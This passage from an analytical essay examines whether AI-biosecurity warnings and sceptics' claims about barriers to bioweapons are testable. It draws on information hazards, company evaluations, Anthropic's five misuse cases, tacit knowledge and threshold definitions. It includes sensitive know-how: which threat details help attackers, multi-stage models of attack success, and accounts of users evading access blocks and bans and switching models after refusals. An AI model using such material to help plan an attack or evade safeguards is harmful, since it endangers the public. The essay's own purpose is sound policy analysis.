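Further testing can sometimes settle the matter quickly. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. It tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. By September 3, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as it reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Biological abilities are harder to test, because researchers can let a model attack real software in an isolated environment but can't ask volunteers to build a weapon.

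### Sunstein's objection and a reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against precaution as a general principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires governments to act against any possible serious harm until someone proves the activity is safe. Sunstein argued that this gives no guidance, because every option, including regulation and doing nothing, carries some possible harm. A regulator who holds back a new drug until it is proven safe protects patients from side effects but leaves some of them to die of the disease. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. People think it gives guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

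The objection applies to AI safeguards because knowledge that might help an attacker can also help someone developing a vaccine. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters sometimes block legitimate questions. It says that one large life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions and that, outside its product for US government networks, only a few hundred other users have them. A biologist at a small university may therefore lose help that a competitor at a large firm still gets, and any medical advance lost that way counts toward C. Sunstein still supported special care against catastrophes, provided that governments also count its costs.

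The rule-out standard can avoid the rest of the objection if the developer states before testing what evidence would clear a model. The developer would have to publish the passing score, the margin for error and the number of participants, and run a trial large enough to clear a harmless model. Some models would then pass and others would fail, so the rule would no longer forbid everything. Anthropic's clearance of Sonnet 4 shows that a model can pass a rule-out test.

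OpenAI has gone some way towards making its Critical level in biology testable. The Astra system card gives numerical thresholds for four tests, three of them informed by a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, models predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. The threshold was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40, so anyone can see that it fell below the threshold. But OpenAI published the thresholds together with the scores, so readers have to trust that it chose the thresholds first. It also called them preliminary and expects to change them, which is sensible for new tests. But if it changes a threshold after seeing a model's score, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it was correcting the test or protecting a conclusion it had already reached.

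## Details withheld because they could help an attacker

A company with excellent evidence might still keep its warning vague, because the details critics need to test it could also help an attacker. Such details include the agent, the method and the gap in current defences. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold some parts of a warning, but not to leave out others, such as the date or the probability.

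### How true information can do harm

The usual name for this problem is an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. The most obvious kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without such detail. For instance, once the United States had shown that an atomic bomb was possible, other countries knew that their own efforts could succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that is already public. Attackers have countless ways of doing harm to choose from, so experts who publicly agree on the worst one shorten the search.

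Attention hazards partly answer 1a3orn's principle of substitution, because even a public fact can become more dangerous when somebody picks it out from thousands of others. But Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues found no clear line in biology between dangerous facts and safe ones. They suggested asking how much a piece of information adds to what is already public, and how many other pieces an attacker would still lack. Suppose a project needs four pieces of knowledge, and an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of working out each one. The chance of getting all four is 1 in 10,000, and publishing one piece raises it to 1 in 1,000. But if the other three are already public, publishing the last one raises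 the chance from 1 in 10 to certainty. If some pieces are harder to discover than others, publishing the hardest one raises the attacker's chance the most.

The danger of publishing a fact also depends on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers would probably find a fact that is easy to look up, so publishing it adds little danger and may help defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may never find even that fact on their own. People who worry mainly about novices therefore have more reason to withhold such facts than people who worry mainly about governments.

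Specialists are wary of demonstrating threats as well as describing them. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in the screening of synthetic DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard and to leave any laboratory demonstration to professionals who work under security classification. No responsible researcher, therefore, would publicly run the most convincing test of many claims about biological threats from AI.

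### Which parts of a warning are dangerous to publish

The parts of an AI-bio threat claim differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

| Part of the claim | What an attacker could gain from it | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Particular agent | A shorter search for something that works | High |
| Technique, or the exact step a model makes easier | A method, or the missing piece of one | High |
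| Weak point in defences | A way to avoid being stopped | High |
| Agent class | Very little beyond what existing warnings contain | Low |
| Type of actor | Almost nothing, since attackers know their own training | Low |
| Scale of harm | Perhaps some encouragement | Fairly low |
| Date | Almost nothing | Low |
| Probability | Little, unless it ranks particular methods | Low |
| Baseline | Little, if it names only general resources | Low |

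Companies already publish several of the low-hazard details. Amodei's warnings have included a scale and a time frame, and Anthropic's threshold specified a type of actor and a baseline. Adding a probability seems unlikely to help an attacker.

A defender could reply that any public talk of mass casualties is an attention hazard, and there is some historical support for this. Lewis and colleagues cite an account in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. But this is an argument against issuing any warning, vague or precise. Once a chief executive has told Congress that AI could help people make biological weapons, adding "with a probability of 2% by 2030" would hardly draw more attention to the possibility.

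Precise warnings may be safer than vague ones. In *Anonymous answers*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours compiled from the replies of 11 biosecurity experts, one argued that exciting stories about garage-built weapons inspire attackers more than the reality does. Real work would take years, cost a great deal and probably end in arrest, and saying so might put people off. This holds only for general statements of difficulty, because an attacker could use a detailed list of obstacles to decide which to solve first.

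Making a warning testable conflicts with safety when it means disclosing the exact step that AI makes easier. A complete answer to 1a3orn's blocker principle, or to the demand by Peppin and colleagues for a full threat model, would identify the hardest step, which is the most dangerous one to reveal. A responsible company should withhold that detail, but it can still name the step in broad terms, such as planning or laboratory troubleshooting.

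### What secrecy costs

Withholding a dangerous detail can also make a mistake harder to detect. In 2013, two papers described what seemed to be a new type of a well-known bacterial toxin and reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Because nobody yet had a treatment, the researchers got permission to publish without the genetic sequence. Leaving it out also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. The claim was testable from the start, but at first very few people could test it. When other laboratories later received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues saw the episode as a sign that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

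Specialists disagree about how much secrecy is worth this cost. The most cautious of the experts who answered 80,000 Hours would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary, and would withhold some broad categories and framings as well as specific threats. The expert compared the field to the early 1940s, when even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Anyone who fully accepted that comparison would avoid most public warnings, including prominent but vague ones.

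Another expert thought that excessive caution was causing much bigger problems than carelessness. In this expert's view, a few people had gained great influence by holding information that others could not see. When the expert could check their reasoning in other areas, they made too many errors to deserve so much trust. The expert suspected that their threat models also contained severe mistakes, but had no way to find them. These are individual opinions, not survey results, so they show the range of views in the field but not how common each one is.

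Secrecy is especially hard on newcomers. They learn which projects senior people approve of without learning why, and may defer to judgments they can't examine. One of the experts recalled that even defining the problem had been surprisingly difficult because nobody was willing to state it. Secrecy can also leave defenders uninformed. Another expert said the government gives the people who check synthetic DNA orders only some of the sequences it considers dangerous.

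Advocates lose credibility when they withhold details. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each. Suppose a finance minister asks an advocate what threat could justify spending that much, and the advocate says the answer is too dangerous to share. The minister can't tell whether the advocate has a strong argument, a weak one or none at all, and has little reason to pay. Sharing some of the details reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Dance reported in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared some worrying chatbot conversations and withheld others as too dangerous. Esvelt was probably right to withhold them, but readers then had to judge the danger without what was presumably the strongest evidence.

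People also keep quiet for reasons other than the risk of helping an attacker. One of the 80,000 Hours experts said people usually avoid accusing countries of having biological weapons programmes because they want to work with those countries in the future.

### Gaps in the companies' test reports

AI companies leave details out of the reports they publish on their own biological tests, and Epoch AI accepted in its June 2025 review of eight developers that they probably withheld some for security. A scoring guide for a plan to acquire a weapon, for example, would list what a good plan contains, so Anthropic had good reason to keep its own private. But Epoch AI thought such hazards were "unlikely to be the full story", because companies also left out details that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's uplift trial. Companies often did not say how hard they had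 tried to draw out a model's full abilities, or who had tried to get dangerous answers out of it.

Differences between companies also suggest that the danger of the details does not fully explain why they are withheld. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini, models of roughly similar ability. Epoch AI found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they had run any such tests. If danger were the reason, companies with similar models should have withheld similar things. Learning that a company had run a test would not help an attacker much either. Cost, competition and public relations probably explain some of the gaps, along with the incentive to test too little that Epoch AI had identified. Epoch AI concluded that outsiders could do little more than trust what the companies said, even those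 that had disclosed the most.

Some of these gaps remained in 2026. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that this model could not replace the rare expertise needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. The finding depended mostly on tests in which people worked with the model. MCNAIR noted that these tests "may involve fewer than ten experts", with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. An exact participant count would help readers weigh the finding without helping an attacker.

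### Anthropic's five biology cases

Besides testing what a model can do, a company can see what its users are trying to do with it. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists using its models for research that could support biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this was, to the company's knowledge, the first time any private company had publicly shared evidence of such potential misuse of its platform.

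Three of the cases involved viruses:

- In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.
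- Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a bird virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher to its weakest class of models, and the company estimated that they gave mainly clerical help.
- A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on how a family of viruses disables the immune system. The project's stated focus was on weakening the virus, and the filters did not block it.

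The other two cases involved non-transmissible toxins. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the explicit aim of finding new painkillers and other drugs. Another redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's filters hardly interfered with either project, because the company had designed them to stop novices making known weapons rather than experts studying new molecules.

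Anthropic said that it was withholding the names of the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques, but it named the virus in the grant application it had blocked and gave recognisable groups for the other viruses. Its main stated reason was that identifying the users or their laboratories could put them at risk. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did "not assert that they intended harm". This is a good reason for withholding names, but it is different from the fear of helping an attacker. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic named China, Russia and Yemen as the locations of conventional weapons projects, where it was much surer of what the users were building.

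Anthropic's main conclusion was that the cases were evidence of serious dual-use research, meaning work with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It linked this research to "state actors of concern" who routinely got around its access controls. In a separate 30-day sweep of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

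In places Anthropic claimed more than its evidence supported. It described the bird virus project as a plan in its very early phases, but also called the case evidence of "active wet-lab research programs" that develop the materials for more dangerous pathogens. Its published support for the second statement was that labels in the researcher's data were consistent with the group having samples of the virus. That makes laboratory work plausible, but readers cannot judge how likely it is without seeing the data.

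### How others read the same cases

Some journalists and experts treated the cases as weapons work. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) said that Anthropic had broken up attempts to develop such weapons. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* more carefully described research that "could potentially aid" weapons development.

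In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quoted two people who had reviewed the document before its release. Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build harmful pathogens. Both went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether the blocked virus research "was meant to be weaponised".

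Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought the cases did not establish a weapons programme. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quoted his view that nobody could determine "what, if any, relationship this research had" to one. He argued that all the pathogens were existing public health threats and that military institutes often study diseases that could affect their own troops. To judge whether the research was linked to weapons, he would want to know the researchers' publication records, institutions and funding, and whether other evidence suggested that the country had an active programme. Outsiders could not check any of this without names that Anthropic withheld to protect the scientists, so they could not settle what the scientists were doing.

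Koblentz acknowledged that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but thought these users might just have wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder much the same. Their point is strong, because everyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to get around the block. If 5% of the virus research from such countries belongs to weapons programmes, learning that a project's scientists evaded the block leaves the chance that it is weapons work at about 5%. If weapons projects are three times as likely as other projects to involve a military institute, learning that a project involves one raises the chance to about 14%. That is enough to justify an investigation, but not to support Weber's description. Weber probably started from a higher figure, since he told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons.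 Without knowing the countries, readers can't tell which starting figure is reasonable.

The cases are also weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic did not estimate how long the grant application that Opus 5 drafted in an hour would have taken without it, or whether the scientists could have done their work with other models. In the case of the blocked grant application, the platform's developer turned to another company's model when Claude refused. Gounder pointed out that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered.

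Other commentators were more concerned about who makes these decisions. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases, but objected that no US policy requires companies to assess their models for such risks. Representative Greg Casar complained in Common Dreams that the public was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Both criticisms hold even if none of the five projects was part of a weapons programme.

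Outsiders can check very little of this. They can't inspect the conversations, confirm the military connection or find out how often Anthropic's investigators suspect innocent scientists. Governments and the other AI companies with which Anthropic shared some of its findings are better placed to check, and confidential review could let more people examine the evidence. But even among governments, secrecy can keep a mistake from being found, as it did with the wrong assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

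Anthropic could have made its account more testable without naming a scientist, a laboratory or a virus. It could have said how many of the 35 research efforts had dual-use potential, which would have helped readers judge whether the word "routinely" was justified, and how many earlier investigations had turned out to involve harmless work. It could also have given its own estimate, however rough, of the chance that each of the five projects was part of a weapons programme.

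## The same vagueness in claims that the barriers will hold

Many people who doubt the warnings also claim that biological weapons are so hard to make that AI will not bring them within reach of many more people. A government that relies on this claim is taking a risk, so people who make it owe the same details as those who issue warnings: which barrier they mean, for which actor, against which AI systems, until when, and what observation would show that the barrier had fallen.

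### Why instructions may not be enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the case for the barriers for more than a decade. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she used past weapons programmes to argue that a programme can gather the right information and expertise and still fail. She extended the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

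Her best evidence comes from two Soviet weapons, one bacterial and one viral. A Russian institute designed both and sent detailed protocols and samples to the production facilities. Staff there could not make either weapon until the designers came to help. A plant in Kazakhstan took five years to produce the bacterial weapon. The designers filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, workforce and local conditions took three more years of experiments. The final weapon differed from the original design.

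Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains such delays by distinguishing several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some is personal, and people may not know they have it, so newcomers can learn it only by working beside them for a long time. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up. Some lies in an organisation's habits of working and reasoning. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, adds the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory work requires, which people learn from mentors rather than from reading.

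Export controls also force a covert programme to buy from scattered sources, and what it buys may not work together. Managers who fear detection tend to organise the work in ways that make it harder for staff to learn. Even a group that produces an agent does not yet have a weapon. Each later stage requires different skills, and the agent can spoil at any of them. Both the American and Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve.

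On this view, a language model helps much less than its fluent answers suggest. A novice cannot tell when its advice is wrong, and even perfect instructions do not give anyone practical skill. An expert can judge the advice better but still has to test it in a laboratory.

The Soviet cases are strong evidence that written protocols were not enough for a state trying to move production to a new factory, but weaker evidence about a small group with modest aims, which might need to solve fewer problems. The plant in Kazakhstan also succeeded eventually, so the barriers delayed production there but did not prevent it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people have announced the end of these barriers with each new technology since the 1980s, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. That record is a good reason to distrust a warning based only on novelty, but it is less useful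 for judging language models, because users can ask a language model what went wrong and can't do that with a gene-editing tool.

### The sceptics' missing details

In a 2024 summary of a podcast with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, George Mason University stated that even using AI "does not overcome this barrier", because new tools require new expertise. The summary did not specify an AI system or a date. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, who also stresses tacit knowledge in weapons work, accepted that AI could become a concern for weapons development but wrote that "that possibility remains distant" (Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*), which could mean five years or fifty.

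"AI could enable an attack" resembles Popper's "there are white ravens", which no observation can refute. Sceptics have a logical advantage here, because a single attack that depended on AI would refute "AI does not overcome this barrier", much as one white raven would refute "all ravens are black". But an attack is a terrible way to discover a mistake, and investigators might never establish that the attacker needed the model. Sceptics therefore need to name an earlier and safer observation that would change their minds.

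The claim that language models cannot supply tacit knowledge can be hard to test because of how "tacit" is defined. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about a RAND paper on the subject, explains one common definition: "once you can express tacit knowledge in words, it's no longer tacit." Under that definition, no language model can ever supply tacit knowledge, because anything it puts into words stops being tacit. The claim is then true by definition, like "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow", and leaves open whether an untrained person with a model could do the work.

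Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's version has more content. She accepts that scientists who work side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words, but says that other kinds remain. She also wants analysts to ask which stage a technology helps with and to observe what scientists can do with AI in practice. These are good proposals, but she does not say what result would show that a barrier had fallen. If a model passes a written test, a sceptic can reply that the test covered only explicit knowledge. If novices then complete a laboratory task, the sceptic can reply that it was only one stage. If a small team completes several stages, the sceptic can reply that the team has not yet combined them into a weapon. Any of these replies might be correct, but together they protect the claim from almost any evidence short of an attack, just as an appeal to future models protects a warning from any weak result.

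### What happens when the stages multiply

The argument about later stages has a simple mathematical form. If an attacker must get through every stage, the overall chance of success P is the product of the chances at each stage, where each chance assumes that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to model computer attacks and calls it an "AND-gate". The table applies the formula, with invented numbers, to an imaginary attacker who must get through four stages.

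| What the AI model does | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Delivery | Successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Helps greatly with planning | 90% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 9 |
| Opens two more routes through production | 50% | 20% | 14.3% | 10% | 14 |
| Raises the chance at every stage by half | 75% | 30% | 7.5% | 15% | 25 |

Even perfect help with planning could only double this attacker's chance, because the attacker already gets through that stage half the time. Help at a single stage can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p, where p is the chance of passing that stage without help. Sceptics are therefore right that a model which only improves written plans adds little. The limit is much higher at a hard stage such as production, where p is 5% and enough help could multiply the overall chance by 20.

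The third row shows what can happen when a stage has several routes, an arrangement Anterola and colleagues call an "OR-gate". Suppose the attacker knows one way through production, with a 5% chance of success, and learns of two equally hard ones from a model. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.05)³, or about 14.3%, so the attacker's overall chance nearly triples even though no route has become easier. This assumes that the attacker can try all three and that the routes fail for unrelated reasons. If the same clumsiness ruins every attempt, the chance stays at 5%, as one would expect from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

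Small amounts of help at many stages can matter more than a lot of help at one. In the last row, no stage becomes easy and production still fails more than nine times in ten, but the chance of success rises about fivefold because the 1.5-fold gains at the four stages multiply (1.5⁴ ≈ 5). A researcher who tested each stage separately with a small group of volunteers could easily miss all four improvements and conclude that the barriers were intact.

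It also matters which actors the numbers describe. Suppose one would-be attacker in 100 is skilled and has a 50% chance of passing each of two stages, while the other 99 have a 1% chance at each. The average chance at each stage is about 1.5%, and multiplying the two averages gives roughly 2 successes per 10,000 attackers. The true figure is about 26, because skilled people make up about a third of those who pass the first stage, and half of them also pass the second. An analyst who multiplied the averages would make the barriers look nearly 12 times as strong as they are. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their computer-attack model neglects such correlations and does not vary the chances by type of actor.

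Nobody has good estimates of the real stage probabilities. When Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons, they found the public evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold. A sceptic who calls the product of the stage probabilities negligible is therefore guessing at least some of them, as is anyone who calls it large.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measured

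The best-known evidence on whether models have acquired tacit knowledge comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that SecureBio published in 2025. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio's team built it. Sixty-eight virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks what happened or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. The team then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, along with some material it considered too hazardous, leaving 322 questions, 221 of them with images.

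OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, about double the 22.1% that human experts averaged in their own specialities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median expert, came out in February 2024, more than a year before the test did. By mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring about 54%, higher than any human expert tested, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

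The people tested scored low even though they do this work for a living. The official answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying that consensus. Models were surprisingly good at it, probably because they had been trained on the writings of many specialists. A model that beats the experts therefore matches a small panel's answers more often, which is impressive but a narrower ability than being a better virologist. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the official one, so the answer key may sometimes be wrong.

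Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested in his interview with Transformer that people call this knowledge tacit because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can. If he is right, part of what sceptics called tacit knowledge was explicit but spread too widely for one person to collect.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that only experienced colleagues can give good troubleshooting advice, but it isn't evidence that models can pass on physical skill. Every answer on the test is written, so the test contains no tacit knowledge under the strict definition. AI companies use the term more loosely. OpenAI's safety document *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, for example, lists "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" as the ability measured by one of its question-and-answer tests. A sceptic and a company can therefore agree about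 everything the models can do and still disagree about whether AI has tacit knowledge.

Another objection is that a novice would not know enough to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, where such advice becomes valuable. A written test cannot show whether beginners get that far.

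### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments which count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. In an earlier version, from June 2025, they had said outright that it was a mistake to assume that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge.

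Brent and McKelvey gave two main reasons. The first was a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He learned from the internet, chose between alternatives when conditions changed and repeatedly worked out why things had failed. Brent and McKelvey thought the chemistry was more complex than routine laboratory work with animal viruses. The second was a series of conversations with three language models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. In their view, "tacit knowledge" consists of separate abilities, and a model can describe each of them in words.

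The Norwegian case does refute the strongest version of the barrier claim, that nobody without formal training can complete a long and difficult technical project alone. It is weak evidence of how often such people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose a man who had succeeded. Persistence also matters, since someone with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A barrier that stops someone who tries once may only delay someone who has months to spare, so a sceptic needs to say how much time the attacker has.

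Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article contains replies to both reasons, although she does not mention Brent and McKelvey. Her first reply is that living agents are unusually sensitive to handling and contamination, so success in chemistry may not carry over to biology. Her second is that analysts who define tacit knowledge as tips that people can write down have left out unconscious skills and the knowledge that only a team has. The second reply is persuasive against the conclusion Brent and McKelvey drew from their conversations, because they showed that models could produce good instructions, and the Soviet factories had good instructions too. It is less persuasive as a defence of the barrier, because someone using a model can show it a photograph of a failed experiment and ask for advice, which a factory manager in Kazakhstan could not do with a written protocol.

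The two sides could settle part of this dispute by watching untrained people do lab work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle live or liquid samples. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 completed a harmless three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. Because the groups were so small and experts helped anyone who got stuck, the result is compatible with a large benefit or none.

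Their observations are more useful than their totals. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes this kind of failure to adapt to local conditions. But when the team switched to o1, the problem seemed to go away. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend starting from an explicit threat model and splitting the task into segments, so that volunteers can attempt each segment even if they failed the one before. Such a trial would measure the chance of success at each stage, with and without AI, and so supply the figures that the stage model lacks.

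### Claims that can expire

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) shows how to describe a barrier more precisely. A committee of US experts assessed what the biological AI tools then available could do, and gave a separate answer for each of three tasks:

- **Designing toxins and other simple molecules.** Tools could already do this, but any resulting threat would probably be local and would not cause an epidemic.
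- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Tools might be able to model a few narrow features connected with virulence, but too little data existed, and the biology was too complex, for them to do much more.
- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The committee also judged that such tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical product. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* likewise says that somebody must still make an AI-generated design and test it to learn whether it works. The National Academies committee said, however, that improvements in automated laboratories could weaken this barrier.

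These statements specify the kind of AI system, the task and in one case the likely scale of harm, and they apply to the tools of a particular time. Anyone can check whether they are still true, and one of them soon came into question. In September 2025 scientists used an AI model to design complete genomes for new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built the viruses, and many were viable, as the podcaster Robert Wiblin said when introducing an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange. On a plain reading, a tool could now do what the committee had said no tool could.

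The committee's sentence on new viruses made no exception for bacteriophages, so the committee would now have to narrow or withdraw it. A defender could answer that bacteriophages do not infect people and that the report was about threats on the scale of an epidemic. That is a fair point about danger, but it does not change what the sentence claimed. The same experiment would not have contradicted an assurance that the possibility "remains distant."

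The committee had prepared for such surprises by recommending an "if-then" strategy, in which a specified development leads to a specified response. For instance, if researchers collected good data linking viral sequences to virulence, the government should test whether models could predict or design virulence. If a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", the government should assess the risk of weapons. The bacteriophage experiment comes close to meeting the second condition, but the committee did not say what share of a model's designs must work to count as "predictably", which makes it harder to judge whether the experiment meets it.

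The report concentrates on specialised biological tools, so its findings give little reassurance about a chatbot that coaches a novice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument matters most for that case, and a sceptic could put it in the same checkable form by predicting that before the end of 2028 fewer than one in ten people without laboratory training, given six months and any publicly available AI model, will complete a harmless stand-in for the production stage. If three in ten succeeded in a large trial, researchers would know, without waiting for an attack, that the production barrier had fallen for novices, whether or not later barriers remained.

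## What uplift, novice, meaningful help and mass casualties mean

A prediction about people "without laboratory training", or a warning that a model could give novices meaningful help towards causing mass casualties, can be tested only if people agree on what the terms mean. AI companies have defined most of these terms because their safety policies depend on them, and two US states have written casualty figures into law. But the definitions differ so much that the same model can exceed one definition's threshold but not another's.

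### The wording now in force

OpenAI's High and Critical levels date from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and European Union laws, repeats both definitions almost word for word. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers new ones. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind's level comes from its September 2025 framework and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

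| Level | Actor | Help | Baseline | Agent | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | "Novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create the threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Known | Not in the definition; the policy as a whole concerns "severe harm" |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enables the expert to develop the threat, or does all the engineering or synthesis itself | None given | Novel for the expert; regulated or novel for the automated system | Could cause millions of deaths, according to the accompanying description |
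| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None given | Known | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | "Functionally substitute" for scarce, world-leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Novel | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
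| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in a set of reference scenarios | Probably a world without generative AI | Not specified | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |

The baseline in the last row is an inference from Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold, which has similar wording. Anterola and colleagues give "without generative AI" as the comparison for that threshold.

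CB-2 is the only level whose own definition fills every column, but an outsider cannot tell from that definition which test result would put a model over the threshold. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations it will use to decide.

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by how much extra harm to expect. Anterola and colleagues point out that, for cyberattacks, the same ability could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. The same could happen in biology. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and each success kills 100 people.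 With one attempt a year, the model adds 0.2 expected deaths a year. With 1,000 attempts, it adds 200. A company that defines its threshold by expected harm therefore needs to estimate how many attempts people will make, which it can't learn by testing the model.

### Who counts as a novice

OpenAI's definition of a "novice" requires a basic relevant technical background, so someone who has never studied science is not strictly a novice, though many readers probably imagine such a person. A model that helped only biology graduates could reach OpenAI's High level. Anthropic's CB-1 is similar, though it avoids the word "novice".

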